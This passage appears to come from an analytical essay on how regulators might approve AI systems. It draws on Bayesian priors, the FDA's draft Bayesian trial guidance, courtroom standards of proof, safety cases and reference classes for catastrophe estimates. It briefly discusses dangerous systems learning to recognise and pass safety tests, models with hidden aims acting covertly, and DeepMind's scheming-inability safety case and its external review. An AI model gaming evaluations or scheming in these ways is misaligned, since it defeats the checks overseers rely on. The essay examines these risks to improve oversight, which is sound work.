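Ji (2026) writes in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* that conventional drug trials also depend on prior beliefs. To decide how many patients to enrol, a company has to assume how patients will fare without the drug and how large an effect to look for. It takes these figures from earlier studies or expert judgement, but the analysis does not treat them as uncertain, so critics have trouble finding and questioning them. A prior hidden in an approval rule is a more serious problem because it determines the approval decision, whereas a poor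 guess about the effect produces a trial of the wrong size.

Defenders of fixed rules can accept the arithmetic and still prefer the rule. Anyone who knows the test's error rates can calculate the prior that the rule implies, and that prior is the same for every applicant. Without a fixed rule, a developer's chances would depend on whether its application went to A or B.

The reply is convincing about equal treatment but less so about publicity. As the table shows, "one pass" implies a different prior at each loss ratio, so a reader cannot work out the prior unless the legislature also publishes the losses. Equal treatment is also less valuable when applicants differ greatly. A braking camera and a general-purpose model that runs other programs would both get an implied prior of 8.8 percent, even if years of records showed that far fewer than 8.8 percent of cameras were dangerous.

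### The FDA's draft guidance

The FDA's January 2026 draft on Bayesian trials is the most detailed attempt by a regulator to say how companies should state a prior. The agency had promised industry the draft as part of its user-fee programme, under which companies help pay for drug reviews. The draft is not binding, and a company may propose another approach that satisfies the law.

The usual limit on false positives, one in 40 trials of a useless drug, is what statisticians call a type I error rate of 2.5 percent. Under the FDA's draft, a company can define success by the posterior instead:

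Pr(d > a) > c

Here d is the size of the drug's effect in the population, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is how probable such an effect has to be. The company must justify a and c before the trial, and specify a criterion for each main outcome.

One way to choose c is to keep the usual error rate. If a drug has to beat its comparator, the company sets a at zero, simulates many trials of a drug with no effect, and raises c until no more than 2.5 percent of them succeed. The FDA considers this suitable when a company uses Bayesian methods mainly to run a complicated trial, such as one that changes as results come in. The agency also suggests it for "noninformative" priors, which express general uncertainty and use no outside evidence.

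If the prior accurately summarises existing evidence, the company may take the posterior at face value. A 98 percent probability that the drug works leaves a 2 percent probability that it does not, and whether that is small enough depends on the circumstances. The draft also allows a criterion that minimises expected loss, counting the harm of approving an ineffective drug and of rejecting an effective one. A and B's limit comes from this calculation, although the FDA suggests no figures for the losses.

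These approaches can lead to different verdicts. An AI regulator that wanted to approve at most 2.5 percent of dangerous systems would require two passes, since 10 percent of them pass once and 1 percent pass twice. B would then have to approve a system at 1.1 percent, which the loss calculation rules out.

#### How a company justifies its prior

Priors based on other studies need the most justification. The FDA asks companies to set the rules for including evidence before they search for it, and to describe every source they used or left out. Companies should also include evidence that casts doubt on the drug. Otherwise a company could build its prior from the most favourable trials and have much of the evidence it needs before enrolling a patient.

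The company should also show how much the prior contributes. A common measure is effective sample size, which expresses a prior as a number of patients. If a prior is equivalent to 200 patients and the trial has 100, most of the information comes from outside the trial. The FDA wants companies to repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors, and to simulate what would happen if the trial results contradicted the prior.

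The weight matters in trials in children because adult results may be so strong that, at full weight, they would meet the success criterion however the children responded. The FDA therefore suggests a prior centred on the benefit seen in adults but with more uncertainty. A company could also combine the adult data with a vague alternative in a "mixture prior", which automatically relies less on the adult data if the children respond differently. The FDA has already accepted borrowed evidence in an adult trial. In 2022 it approved Rebyota, a treatment to prevent recurrent *C. difficile* infection, after a main analysis that formally included data from an earlier trial.

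Borrowing favourable evidence usually raises the type I error rate above 2.5 percent. The FDA advises against judging a prior by this increase, because the error rate is calculated assuming that the drug has no effect, while anyone who accepts the prior thinks it probably has one. For these trials, the agency looks instead at measures such as the share of successful trials in which the drug really works. Harrell's *Implications of the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance* (2026) describes this as the first time the agency has proposed purely Bayesian measures of a trial's performance.

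The FDA's reasoning is coherent, but following it means giving up a check that works even when the prior is wrong. Simulations with pessimistic assumptions replace some of that protection, provided the agency acts on the results.

The FDA relaxes its control of error rates mainly where earlier studies can supply the prior. That is more realistic for driving systems than for AI catastrophes, so an AI regulator that followed the FDA's reasoning would have to keep controlling error rates for the gravest risks.

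The guidance still appears to be a draft. The FDA invited comments by 13 March 2026, and RAPS's *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods* reports broad support, along with requests for clarification and new examples. *Bayesian Approaches in Drug Development*, an article on dose finding, lists improvements for the final version and criticizes the FDA for not explaining when companies should prefer to control the usual error rate. Other regulators are moving in the same direction. Duke-Margolis' *RWE Collaborative Comment Letter on Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials* (2026) reports that China's regulator has issued guidance on borrowing outside evidence and that the European Medicines Agency has published a concept paper.

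### The exchange in JAMA

In March 2026 the medical journal JAMA published three commentaries on the draft. In one, *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek welcomed the draft and called its change on error rates "a major break from the past". Więcek had been less enthusiastic in January. In *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), he was discouraged that the agency listed control of the usual error rate first. In JAMA, he and his co-authors saw the logic of keeping that control for noninformative priors, because a Bayesian analysis with such a prior works much like a conventional one.

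They knew that a company might choose a favorable prior, so they proposed that the company state its prior clearly and that reviewers be able to assess its influence on the result. They also wanted the company and the agency to agree on the success criteria in advance.

Gelman and colleagues argue that the FDA should also use Bayesian methods in its own decisions. They cite a survey of 912 applications, which found that the agency did not consistently refer to its earlier reasoning. The agency approved some drugs on a later review only because officials had reinterpreted the existing evidence. They also cite Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine, which a senior official refused to review in February 2026 because the company had not compared it with high-dose competitors in older adults. The agency reversed the decision a week later. They suggest that the agency could have built a prior from other flu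 vaccine trials and weighed the risks and benefits for older people without a new trial.

The survey is decent evidence that the agency's unstated judgement varies. The vaccine case is less persuasive because the official's objection was partly about which comparison Moderna was obliged to make for older patients, and a prior cannot settle that question.

Jack Lee, Frank Harrell, Lisa LaVange and David Spiegelhalter also supported the draft. In their commentary, they argued that a Bayesian analysis answers the real question, whether the drug works, by calculating the probability of benefit. Gelman, discussing the commentary in a blog post, *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials*, disliked the yes-or-no framing because a drug's effect varies between people and over time. When readers pointed out that approval is itself a yes-or-no decision, he agreed but replied that the underlying facts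 need not be yes-or-no. His objection also applies to A and B, who treat every system as either safe or dangerous. A real system might be harmless in most uses and harmful in a few, and an official would have to weigh each possible harm by its probability and severity.

Scott Evans, Thomas Fleming, Holly Janes and Lori Dodd were much warier. *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* reports that they accepted Bayesian methods had been useful in some settings, but warned that these methods could compromise standards of evidence. They feared that companies would give up the benefits of randomisation, bring in their own priors at the expense of objectivity, and rely on strong assumptions that could not always be verified.

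Gelman thinks they are wrong about randomisation, because a Bayesian analysis relies on the random assignment of patients when it uses the trial's own data. But borrowed data may come from patients who were not randomised. The FDA acknowledges that borrowing from non-randomised comparisons usually requires more assumptions, and less plausible ones.

Gelman concedes that a bad prior can produce a bad posterior, and he relies on transparency to expose it. One reader of *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* asked why a regulator would let the company choose the prior, and called this a conflict of interest. Gelman replied that companies already choose the statistical model and the effect size they plan for, and that a company's prior is acceptable if the company can justify it. The regulator's reviewers therefore need enough expertise to recognise a prior that favours the company and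 enough authority to reject it. This could be difficult in AI, where the developer usually knows far more about its system than anyone else.

Gelman also accepts that Bayesian methods need extra assumptions. He thinks a large, clean trial gives much the same answer with or without Bayesian methods, and that they help when the data are sparse or noisy. But sparse or noisy data are also the least able to correct a bad prior, so Evans and his colleagues have good reason to worry about such trials.

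### Sceptical and enthusiastic priors

Regulators can limit a company's influence by judging the evidence from deliberately opposed starting points. Spiegelhalter and colleagues developed this approach for drug trials. A sceptical prior makes a large benefit improbable, and an enthusiastic prior makes a benefit probable. If a trial stops early because the drug seems to work, the results should be enough to convince the sceptic. If it stops because the drug seems useless, they should convince the enthusiast.

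Suppose a drug trial finds a benefit of 10 points on a health scale, with a 95 percent interval from 2 to 18, and success requires a 97.5 percent probability of some benefit. With a flat prior, which treats every effect size as equally likely, that probability is 99.3 percent. With an enthusiastic prior, centred on 10 and carrying as much information as the trial, it is 99.97 percent. With an equally informative sceptical prior, centred on zero, it is 95.8 percent, so the drug fails only if the regulator uses the sceptical prior.

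The FDA considers a sceptical prior reasonable when several closely related drugs have failed, or when a new drug is unlikely to be much better than an existing one. It notes, however, that such priors have not been standard practice. Gelman writes in *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* that some sceptical priors are centred on zero and others on harm. He recommends zero as the default, which amounts to assuming that most effects are small.

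When the claim is that an AI system is safe, B is the sceptic and A is the enthusiast. A regulator could approve a system once B was convinced that it was safe, and refuse it once A was convinced that it was dangerous. With a limit of 1 percent, B needs three passes to be convinced. Three failures in a row would make A 98 percent confident that the system was dangerous. Neither official has to adopt the other's prior. But mixed results might convince neither of them, and the regulator would then need to decide who bears the burden of proof.

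### Working backwards from the result

Robert Matthews and Leonhard Held, both statisticians, have developed methods that start from the result and ask what prior would overturn it. Take a trial whose 95 percent interval runs from L to U, with both ends above zero, and a sceptic whose prior is a bell curve centred on zero. The trial just fails to convince the sceptic if the sceptic's own 95 percent interval extends this far on either side of zero:

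(U − L)² ÷ (4 × √(U × L))

For the interval from 2 to 18, this comes to 10.7 points. Someone who started out 95 percent sure that the effect was no larger than 10.7 points in either direction could dismiss the trial. That is not an extreme view, since it allows for the 10-point benefit that the trial found. If a larger trial had found the same benefit with an interval from 6 to 14, the limit would be 1.7 points, and a critic could dismiss the trial only after starting out 95 percent sure that the drug had almost no effect.

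For a pass-or-fail safety test, the cutoffs in the table of implied priors serve the same purpose. A developer could report the relevant cutoff with its test results, and the regulator could judge whether a prior that high was reasonable. This is often easier than agreeing on the correct prior. At a loss ratio of 99, only someone with a prior above 90 percent would still refuse approval after three passes, and few people would defend a prior that high for an ordinary product. The cutoff after two passes is 48 percent, which is less helpful because one of the officials starts at 50 percent and would still refuse.

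### Fixing a Bayesian procedure in advance

Officials can approve a prior rather than invent one for each case. *Is control of type I error rate needed in Bayesian clinical trial designs?* (Arjas and Gasbarra, 2026) describes a drug trial in which the regulator approves a prior and sets a limit on the probability of a false positive before the first patient enrols. At each scheduled look at the data, the researchers calculate the probability that the drug is no better than the existing treatment, or not better by a required margin. They declare success if this probability is below the regulator's limit. The company has its own prior, but uses it only to decide whether to give up. This largely removes the conflict of interest, because the company's optimism cannot help its drug succeed.

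Arjas and Gasbarra also argue that researchers need not adjust for checking the results repeatedly. In a conventional trial, each extra check gives a useless drug another chance to succeed, so the statistician has to tighten the threshold. A posterior counts all the results, including the bad ones. If A's system fails once and then passes, A's figure ends at 1.9 percent, which is worse than the initial 1 percent.

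This protection depends on the prior. Harrell explains in *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design* that the rate of wrong positive conclusions is acceptable by definition if the analyst and the reviewer have the same prior, and he uses simulations to study what happens when their priors differ. Suppose the law adopts A's prior and the office expects about 0.1 percent of the systems that pass to be dangerous. If half of the systems submitted are actually dangerous, 9.5 percent of those that pass will be dangerous. The conventional error rate does not depend on the prior, so it is worth reporting even when the verdict does not depend on it.

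A legislature could enact a prior of 50 percent for danger and a loss ratio of 99, and have an independent body measure the test's error rates. With the test in the example, officials would require three passes, just as they would under a law that specified three passes directly. The two laws would differ if the test became less reliable, for example if 30 percent of dangerous systems learned to pass it instead of 10. Three passes would then leave the probability of danger at about 3 percent. The law that specified three passes would still permit approval, but the law that specified the prior and the losses would require a fourth pass, which would bring the probability just below 1 percent.

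One law fixes the number of passes in advance, which is easier for developers to plan around and harder for officials to bend. The other fixes the prior and the loss ratio, which keeps the limit on risk constant when the test changes. But it also requires someone to keep measuring how good the test is, and developers will have a stake in the result.

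## The case for deciding as a court does

Jurors also start from different beliefs, and nobody asks them to state a prior or agree on one. Court procedure is supposed to keep those beliefs out of the verdict. A judge decides which evidence the jurors may hear, and they must base their verdict on that evidence alone. The law sets a standard of proof, a court's version of an evidential standard, and gives one side the burden of meeting it. Each side can challenge the other's evidence. A judge who sits without a jury normally has to give reasons, and a higher court can overturn the verdict if the reasons are bad.

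An AI regulator could copy most of a court's procedure. A developer would argue before a panel that its system was safe, an independent opponent would argue that it was dangerous, and the panel would publish its reasons. The panel would have to reach a decision however poor the evidence. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains that when the evidence is insufficient or contradictory, courts still decide the case, ruling against the side with the burden of proof.

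A public record lets an appeal court find mistakes in the evidence. In People v. Collins, a California robbery case described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the prosecutor had a mathematician multiply the supposed frequencies of features such as a beard, a moustache and a yellow convertible. This gave a 1 in 12 million chance that a random couple would have them all, and the jury convicted. The state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968, because men with beards often have moustaches too and nobody had a reliable source for the frequencies. The court could check the numbers because they were on the record, but no appeal would have uncovered a juror's private view that the couple looked guilty.

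### Three standards of proof

In most civil disputes, the party with the burden of proof has to show that its version of the facts is more likely true than not, a standard called the balance of probabilities. American courts require clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard, for some weightier civil decisions, such as committing someone to hospital against their will. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, or the court must acquit. Someone acquitted of a killing can therefore still be found liable for it in a civil court. A jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder in 1995, but the victims' families later won a civil suit against him.

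Judges have never agreed on what "beyond reasonable doubt" means. Some equate it with moral certainty, others with the confidence a reasonable person would need before acting in their most important affairs. One federal court decided in 1988 that jurors needed no definition. Jon Newman, then chief judge of a federal appeals court, found it unsettling to use a formula that "will become less clear the more we explain it", a remark quoted in *Is Reasonable Doubt Reasonable* (2003). According to *Laudan's Error. Reasonable Doubt and Acquittals of Guilty People*, the philosopher Larry Laudan argued that the formula is not a genuine standard of proof, because it turns the strength of the evidence into a matter of a juror's subjective confidence.

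Some defend the vagueness of "reasonable doubt". Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, notes that it lets a judge or jury apply whatever standard best suits the case. But supporters of fixed rules want to take this discretion away from officials, and telling developers to remove reasonable doubt would do little to help them plan their tests.

Legal probabilists would replace the words with numbers. They treat a standard of proof as a threshold that the probability of guilt or liability, given the evidence, must exceed. They set the threshold by weighing losses, as with the 1 percent limit on danger. It is 90 percent if convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and 50 percent if the two errors are equally bad, as they may be in a civil case.

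The table applies common numerical readings of the standards to official A, who starts with a 1 percent probability of danger, and official B, who starts with 50 percent. It assumes that the developer has to prove safety.

| Standard | Probability of safety required | Passes A needs | Passes B needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of probabilities | above 50% | none | one |
| Clear and convincing evidence | about 75% to 80% | none | one |
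| Beyond reasonable doubt | above about 95% | none | two |
| The 1 percent limit on danger | above 99% | one | three |

A is ready to approve under all three legal standards before seeing any test results, so naming a standard does not make A and B agree. A court would not accept this, because a party with the burden of proof loses if it offers no evidence, however plausible its story.

### The juror's prior

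A probabilist therefore has to find a prior that suits a trial. Even odds of guilt would conflict with the presumption of innocence. Another suggestion is to divide the probability equally among everyone who could have committed the crime, but sometimes it is unclear whether there was a crime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether a prior of 0.001 would be low enough, or whether it should be 0.000001. The choice could decide a case. If the only evidence is a forensic match that an innocent person would produce one time in a million, the first prior leads to a 99.9 percent probability of guilt, and the second to 50 percent.

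Laudan, in *Why Presuming Innocence is Not a Bayesian Prior*, argues that this search is misconceived. He doubts that jurors can make themselves strongly believe in a stranger's innocence without evidence for it. They also don't need to, because their verdict is about whether the prosecution has proved guilt, and an acquittal leaves open whether the defendant did it. Laudan also points to a standard American instruction that jurors must presume innocence throughout their deliberations until they are satisfied of guilt. A belief in innocence ought to weaken gradually as incriminating evidence comes in, so the instruction makes sense only if jurors are presuming that the prosecution has not yet proved guilt.

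On this reading, an official who is 99 percent sure that a system is safe can still truthfully report that the developer has proved nothing. That seems right about A before the first test. It is less helpful afterwards, because A cannot use Laudan's argument to work out how many passes amount to proof.

Jefferys, a professor who teaches Bayesian methods, replied to Laudan that a prior and a presumption of innocence are compatible. He would express "beyond reasonable doubt" through the losses assigned to wrong verdicts, and use the prior for what a juror should believe before hearing the evidence. His students in Vermont generally treated the execution of an innocent person as an infinite loss, so no evidence could justify a death sentence. Some of his students in Texas chose losses that allowed sufficiently strong evidence to justify one. If jurors differ as much as these students, two juries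 can apply the same words to the same evidence with very different thresholds.

Laudan and Jefferys agree that jurors should not hold the prosecution itself against the defendant. Jefferys's reason is that police and prosecutors acted on evidence that the jury is about to hear, so a juror who began by thinking "they must have arrested him for something" would count that evidence twice. An AI regulator could make a similar mistake in the developer's favour by treating the application itself as evidence of safety. A company that applies presumably believes its system is safe, but that belief rests largely on tests it will submit with the application.

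Courts ignore other information for reasons that apply less well to AI. Jurors are supposed to disregard the conviction rate at trial, which Laudan estimates at about 80 percent. Using crime statistics as priors would expose innocent members of some groups to a greater risk of conviction. A braking camera has no comparable claim to be treated as an individual, and a regulator that ignored the safety record of similar cameras would be discarding good evidence.

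Courts also lack a proven record of accuracy that a regulator could rely on. Laudan knew of perhaps fifteen studies of wrongful convictions, none of which put the rate above 5 percent, but he considered such estimates precarious. He found it ironic that American judges may exclude an expert who cannot state a method's error rate, when the courts do not know their own error rate.

### High probability without proof

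Suppose 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack and kill a guard, and nobody can tell which one took no part. If the state prosecutes a prisoner at random, the probability that he is guilty is 99 percent, which is above any threshold that probabilists usually propose. Yet most people think the court should acquit him. Philosophers call this the proof paradox, and many conclude that proof requires more than a high probability.

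The same problem arises in approvals. Suppose 999 of the last 1,000 braking systems turned out to be safe. An official who relied on that record alone would estimate about a 0.1 percent chance that the next one is dangerous. That is below the 1 percent limit, so the official could approve it untested, but most people would still want the brakes tested.

One explanation is that convicting on statistics alone weakens incentives. If a court would convict everyone in the yard that way, a prisoner gains no legal advantage by not taking part. Ross credits the general argument to David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher, but doubts that cases like this are common enough to affect how people behave. The argument is stronger for approvals because developers study the rules. A developer that could get approval based on the record of other companies' products would have less reason to make its own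 product safe.

Probabilists reply that the intuition may be a bias. Courts convict on the word of an eyewitness, although witnesses under stress are often less than 99 percent reliable. Ross also imagines that the prisoners escape and the police recapture one of them. His DNA matches the main profile on a knife used in the murder, and the chance of a random match is one in ten million. Ross thinks that refusing to convict him now seems far-fetched, even though all the evidence is arguably still statistical.

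This reply shows that statistics can be enough for a conviction, but it does not explain why the original 99 percent seems too weak. To explain that, it helps to consider how different a reasonable juror's starting assumptions might have been.

### Doubt from any reasonable starting point

In *Reasonable doubt and reasonable priors*, Abrams proposes that jurors convict only if the evidence removes doubt from every starting probability of guilt they find reasonable, not just their own. Under this proposal, a doubt is reasonable if it survives the evidence from at least one of those starting points.

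The proposal depends on distinguishing rational beliefs from reasonable ones. For a strict subjective Bayesian, any prior is rational if its probabilities are consistent with one another. Some consistent prior will leave room for doubt on almost any evidence, so a court that had to rule out doubt under every rational prior could hardly ever convict. Abrams would exclude priors that are consistent but unreasonable. A juror who trusts doctors might recognise that someone else could reasonably trust them less, and acquit if the case depended on a doctor's testimony. The juror could convict if the only way to doubt the defendant's guilt was to start out convinced of a conspiracy theory.

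The test gives plausible answers about the prison yard. A juror might begin by thinking that this prisoner had a 1 percent chance of joining such an attack and that each of the others had a 99 percent chance. If the men decided independently, that juror ends up 99 percent sure that this prisoner was the one who stood aside. As long as such a starting point is reasonable, the numbers alone do not prove guilt. The DNA match is enough to prove it, because even this juror would then put the odds of guilt at about 100,000 to 1.

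It also fits the presumption of innocence. The law can require jurors to include a starting point that favours the defendant, whatever they privately believe. Abrams suggests they work backwards, without arithmetic, by asking what they would have to assume to doubt the defendant's guilt and whether that assumption is unreasonable.

In the opening example, suppose that any prior probability of danger from 1 to 50 percent is reasonable, and that a probability of 1 percent or more counts as a doubt. One pass is then not enough, and two fall just short because B still has a doubt. Three passes satisfy even B, the most worried official. Under this standard, A and B can give the same verdict without changing their beliefs. A still thinks one pass was plenty, but has to admit that B's doubt was reasonable until the third.

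The number of passes required depends on the most pessimistic prior in the set. If a prior of 99 percent were also reasonable, the developer would need five passes, because four would leave the probability of danger at 1.2 percent. Abrams leaves the boundary of the reasonable set largely to the juror's own judgement, so two jurors with identical beliefs can give different verdicts because they disagree about which other beliefs are reasonable. Private beliefs can therefore still influence the verdict through the choice of boundary, and deciding where to draw it is the hardest problem in using the test for approval decisions.

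Officials can also reasonably disagree about how reliable the test is. If dangerous systems recognise the test and pass it 80 percent of the time instead of 10, three passes lower B's estimate of the probability that the system is dangerous only from 50 to about 37 percent, and B would need 27 passes. A developer would do better to argue, with evidence, that its systems cannot recognise the test. The panel would then judge that argument as well as the test results.

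### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British regulators first formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, and the practice later spread to other industries. By 2014, three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases written in one standard graphical notation. The usual legal test in Britain is whether the remaining risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means an operator must keep reducing a risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain.

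*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out an early and influential way to make a safety case for advanced AI. The developer first describes the system and where it will run, then lists the outcomes it must prevent, such as the theft of the model. It justifies its assumptions about the setting, divides the system into parts, and argues that no part is likely to cause one of those outcomes by itself. Finally, it argues the same for the parts working together. The developer aims to show that the probability of a catastrophe over a fixed period of use is below a limit, for example 0.1 percent.

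The developer can argue that the system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would behave well even if it could do harm. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to need the later arguments as models became more capable. They added a fourth argument for when systems become too complex for people to assess, in which the developer relies on a trustworthy AI adviser's assessment. Other safety cases are comparative. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which the developer claims that its system is at least as safe as an existing alternative for a given task, and has to explain why the alternative is a fair comparison.

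A reviewer can accept every step of such an argument and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion. In the version by Clymer and colleagues, an argument from incapability has six claims:

- A red team, a group that plays the attacker, has found ways the system could cause a catastrophe.
- A system that fails certain safe substitute tasks could not carry out those plans.
- The system fails the substitute tasks even after extra training on them.
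- That training reliably brings out hidden abilities.
- The system will stay incapable for as long as it is in use.
- The red team is about as good at finding dangerous plans as real attackers would be.

If a reviewer is 95 percent sure of each of six independent claims, the probability that all six are true is about 74 percent. Lawyers know this problem from civil trials, where two independent claims that are each 70 percent likely are together only 49 percent likely. Some legal scholars think the court should judge the whole story at once. The reviewer of a safety case should do the same, because the conclusion can be weak even when each claim is convincing.

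### Putting a system on trial

The developer usually writes the safety case and may leave out a danger that the reviewer then fails to notice. Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft, proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" that concentrate on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues suggested that regulators review both a safety case and a risk case, with the risk case written by an independent team of experts. The two sides would answer each other, ideally in person, and the regulator would decide. Clymer and colleagues described this as putting AI systems "on trial", and wanted regulators to pay for the independent team so that at least as much expert effort went into the risk case as into the safety case.

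Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that Haddon-Cave never meant them to accompany safety cases. This is a fair correction to the history of the idea, but it is weak evidence about whether an opposing case would help an AI regulator, because nobody had tried using one in AI regulation when the ministry made its decision.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a later review that resembled a trial. Six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months examining Google DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. DeepMind had argued that a model with hidden aims could cause severe harm only if it understood its own situation and was as good at covert action as the most skilled humans. It used test results to argue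 that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. The reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, and wrote three counter-cases.

The reviewers' best objection was that severe harm may not require stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody had tried to hide anything. They also cited Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after installing faulty code. That example is weaker because the loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. But the CrowdStrike case is enough to show that one bad change can get past ordinary controls and do enormous damage.

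The reviewers also weighed Gemini's test results, but chose not to publish likelihood ratios because the necessary estimates were "highly subjective" and the tests overlapped. Instead they graded the evidence in words, as moderate support for the claim that Gemini could not do the tasks DeepMind had designed, and only weak support for the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use. Grading in words avoids false precision, as it does in a courtroom, but another panel could easily interpret "moderate" differently.

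The exercise suggests that an opponent can find important gaps without much money or inside access. It is less clear whether a panel could have reached a verdict. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make a decision or had written it only as research. They had little contact with the company and had to guess what the system included and where employees would use it. A real tribunal would need the power to demand that information. It would also need to review each model in less than three months if developers kept releasing models every few weeks.

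A body that decides as a court does would also need members who understand the case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that a polished safety case no longer shows that anyone understands it, because its authors may have worked in a hurry or had an AI write much of it. They would have decision-makers sign a statement of what they do and do not understand, and demonstrate that they can explain the argument, use it to make predictions and challenge it. This requires more than a judge's written reasons, which an AI could also draft. The researchers tried the method on two scenarios, one involving a fictional robotics company, but have not yet tested whether it can detect a decision-maker who does not understand the case.

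### Past acts and future conduct

A criminal court has to establish what somebody did. Witnesses may forget or lie, but the event itself can no longer change. A regulator, by contrast, has to predict what a system will do, in places and with users that nobody has seen yet.

Clymer and colleagues describe two ways in which good evidence about the past can mislead a regulator about the future. First, conditions of use may differ from test conditions. For example, millions of users may put far more effort into defeating the safeguards than the testers did. Second, rare inputs may cause disastrous behaviour that testing never revealed. If one request in a million does so, a developer that tries 10,000 random requests has a 99 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong, but ten million requests from the public would trigger the behaviour about ten times on average. The panel could therefore judge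 the test results perfectly and still approve a dangerous system.

The system can change as well. DeepMind's argument relied partly on Gemini's limited awareness of its own situation, but its reviewers pointed out that developers are working to improve this ability because it makes products more useful. The reviewers wanted any safety case to state how long it remains valid and what behaviour would invalidate it. Clymer and colleagues proposed that auditors keep checking after release, and that regulators withdraw approval if the argument no longer holds.

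Feakins and colleagues think even that starts too late. They complain that AI developers tend to argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft engineers test engines too, for instance by firing birds into them, but their safety argument also covers how they designed the engine and how the operator will maintain it until it is scrapped. A similar safety case for AI would begin before training, with decisions such as which dangerous material to leave out of the data, and would continue until the developer retired the system.

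A single hearing before release cannot do all of this. The regulator could still use a court's methods, with an opposing side and published reasons, but it would have to follow the system from design onwards and reopen the case whenever the system or its use changed substantially. Criminal courts rarely have to do anything similar, but an AI system can gain new abilities and millions of users soon after it is approved.

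## What to do when no neutral prior exists

Official B's starting probability of 50 percent depends on how B divides the possibilities, so A has grounds to object to it as a neutral prior. It follows from the principle of indifference, an old rule that gives possibilities the same probability when nothing favours one over another. Someone who knows nothing about a system and divides the possibilities into "safe" and "dangerous" gives each 50 percent. But someone who splits "dangerous" into prone to sabotage, easy to misuse and likely to fail by accident has four possibilities, counting "safe", and the same rule then gives a 75 percent probability that the system is dangerous.

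The same trouble arises with failure rates. Suppose a system has passed 100 tests without a failure, and a regulator wants the chance that it fails the next one. Statisticians have proposed at least three priors to express ignorance about the rate. The uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, named after the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100. The Haldane prior, after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, puts practically all its weight at the two ends. Each works as if the tester had already seen *a* failures and *a* passes, so after *n* passes the chance of a failure on the next test is

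a ÷ (n + 2a)

where *a* is 1 for the uniform prior, ½ for Jeffreys and 0 for Haldane.

| Passes, with no failures | Uniform | Jeffreys | Haldane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 0 |
| 100 | 0.98% | 0.50% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0 |

An official who starts from the Haldane prior is in effect certain after one pass that the system never fails, which is absurd. The estimates from the uniform and Jeffreys priors stay about a factor of two apart however many tests the system passes. A single failure in the 100 tests would bring all three estimates closer together, at 2.0 percent (uniform), 1.5 percent (Jeffreys) and 1.0 percent (Haldane), so the choice of prior matters most when there are no failures. It matters even more if the law requires confidence that the failure rate is below a limit. After 100 tests without a failure, the probability that the rate is below one in 1,000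 is about 10 percent with the uniform prior and 35 percent with Jeffreys.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave the best-known example of the problem. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, and someone asks how likely it is that the next cube's side is at most half a metre. Spreading the probability evenly over the possible lengths gives one half, over the possible face areas one quarter, and over the possible volumes one eighth, though all three answers use the same information about the factory.

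An AI regulator could easily run into this problem. Suppose a model handles 1,000 requests a day. If its failure rate is 0.07 percent per request, it has a 50 percent chance of failing at least once in a day. An official who considers every daily chance of failure equally likely would therefore see a 50 percent probability that the model is at least this reliable. An official who considers every failure rate per request equally likely would put that probability at 0.07 percent.

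### The choice of reference class

Past frequencies would supply a prior if everyone agreed on which past cases to count. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, treat this problem as a matter of degree. A car insurer has to choose, for example, between counting all drivers in a city and all drivers of a certain age, but the choice might change its estimates by only 20 percent. They think no past event is similar enough to human extinction caused by AI to count.

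*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, by Freitas-Groff, looks for comparable events from which to estimate a prior. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system with superhuman abilities in every domain. One reference class is the arrival of a much more intelligent species, such as humans, which on average drove about 6.7 percent of other species extinct. Earlier inventions that seemed threatening give about 3.9 percent, serious defects in consumer products 2.3 percent, and known extinction threats such as asteroids 0.005 percent. The prior for extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one combines the classes.

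Regulators who agree on a reference class can still derive different estimates from it. The 6.7 percent figure for new species is an arithmetic mean, while the geometric mean of the same data is 0.5 percent. The estimate from earlier inventions needs its own prior, because none of them has caused human extinction. Freitas-Groff used the Jeffreys prior and acknowledges that the result depends heavily on that choice. A uniform prior would roughly double the estimate.

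Critics call this kind of dispute "reference-class tennis", in which each side answers the other with its favourite comparison. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them at least reveals which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. That is useful to a regulator who wants officials to defend their priors, but it does not produce a neutral prior.

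### The objective Bayesian's answer

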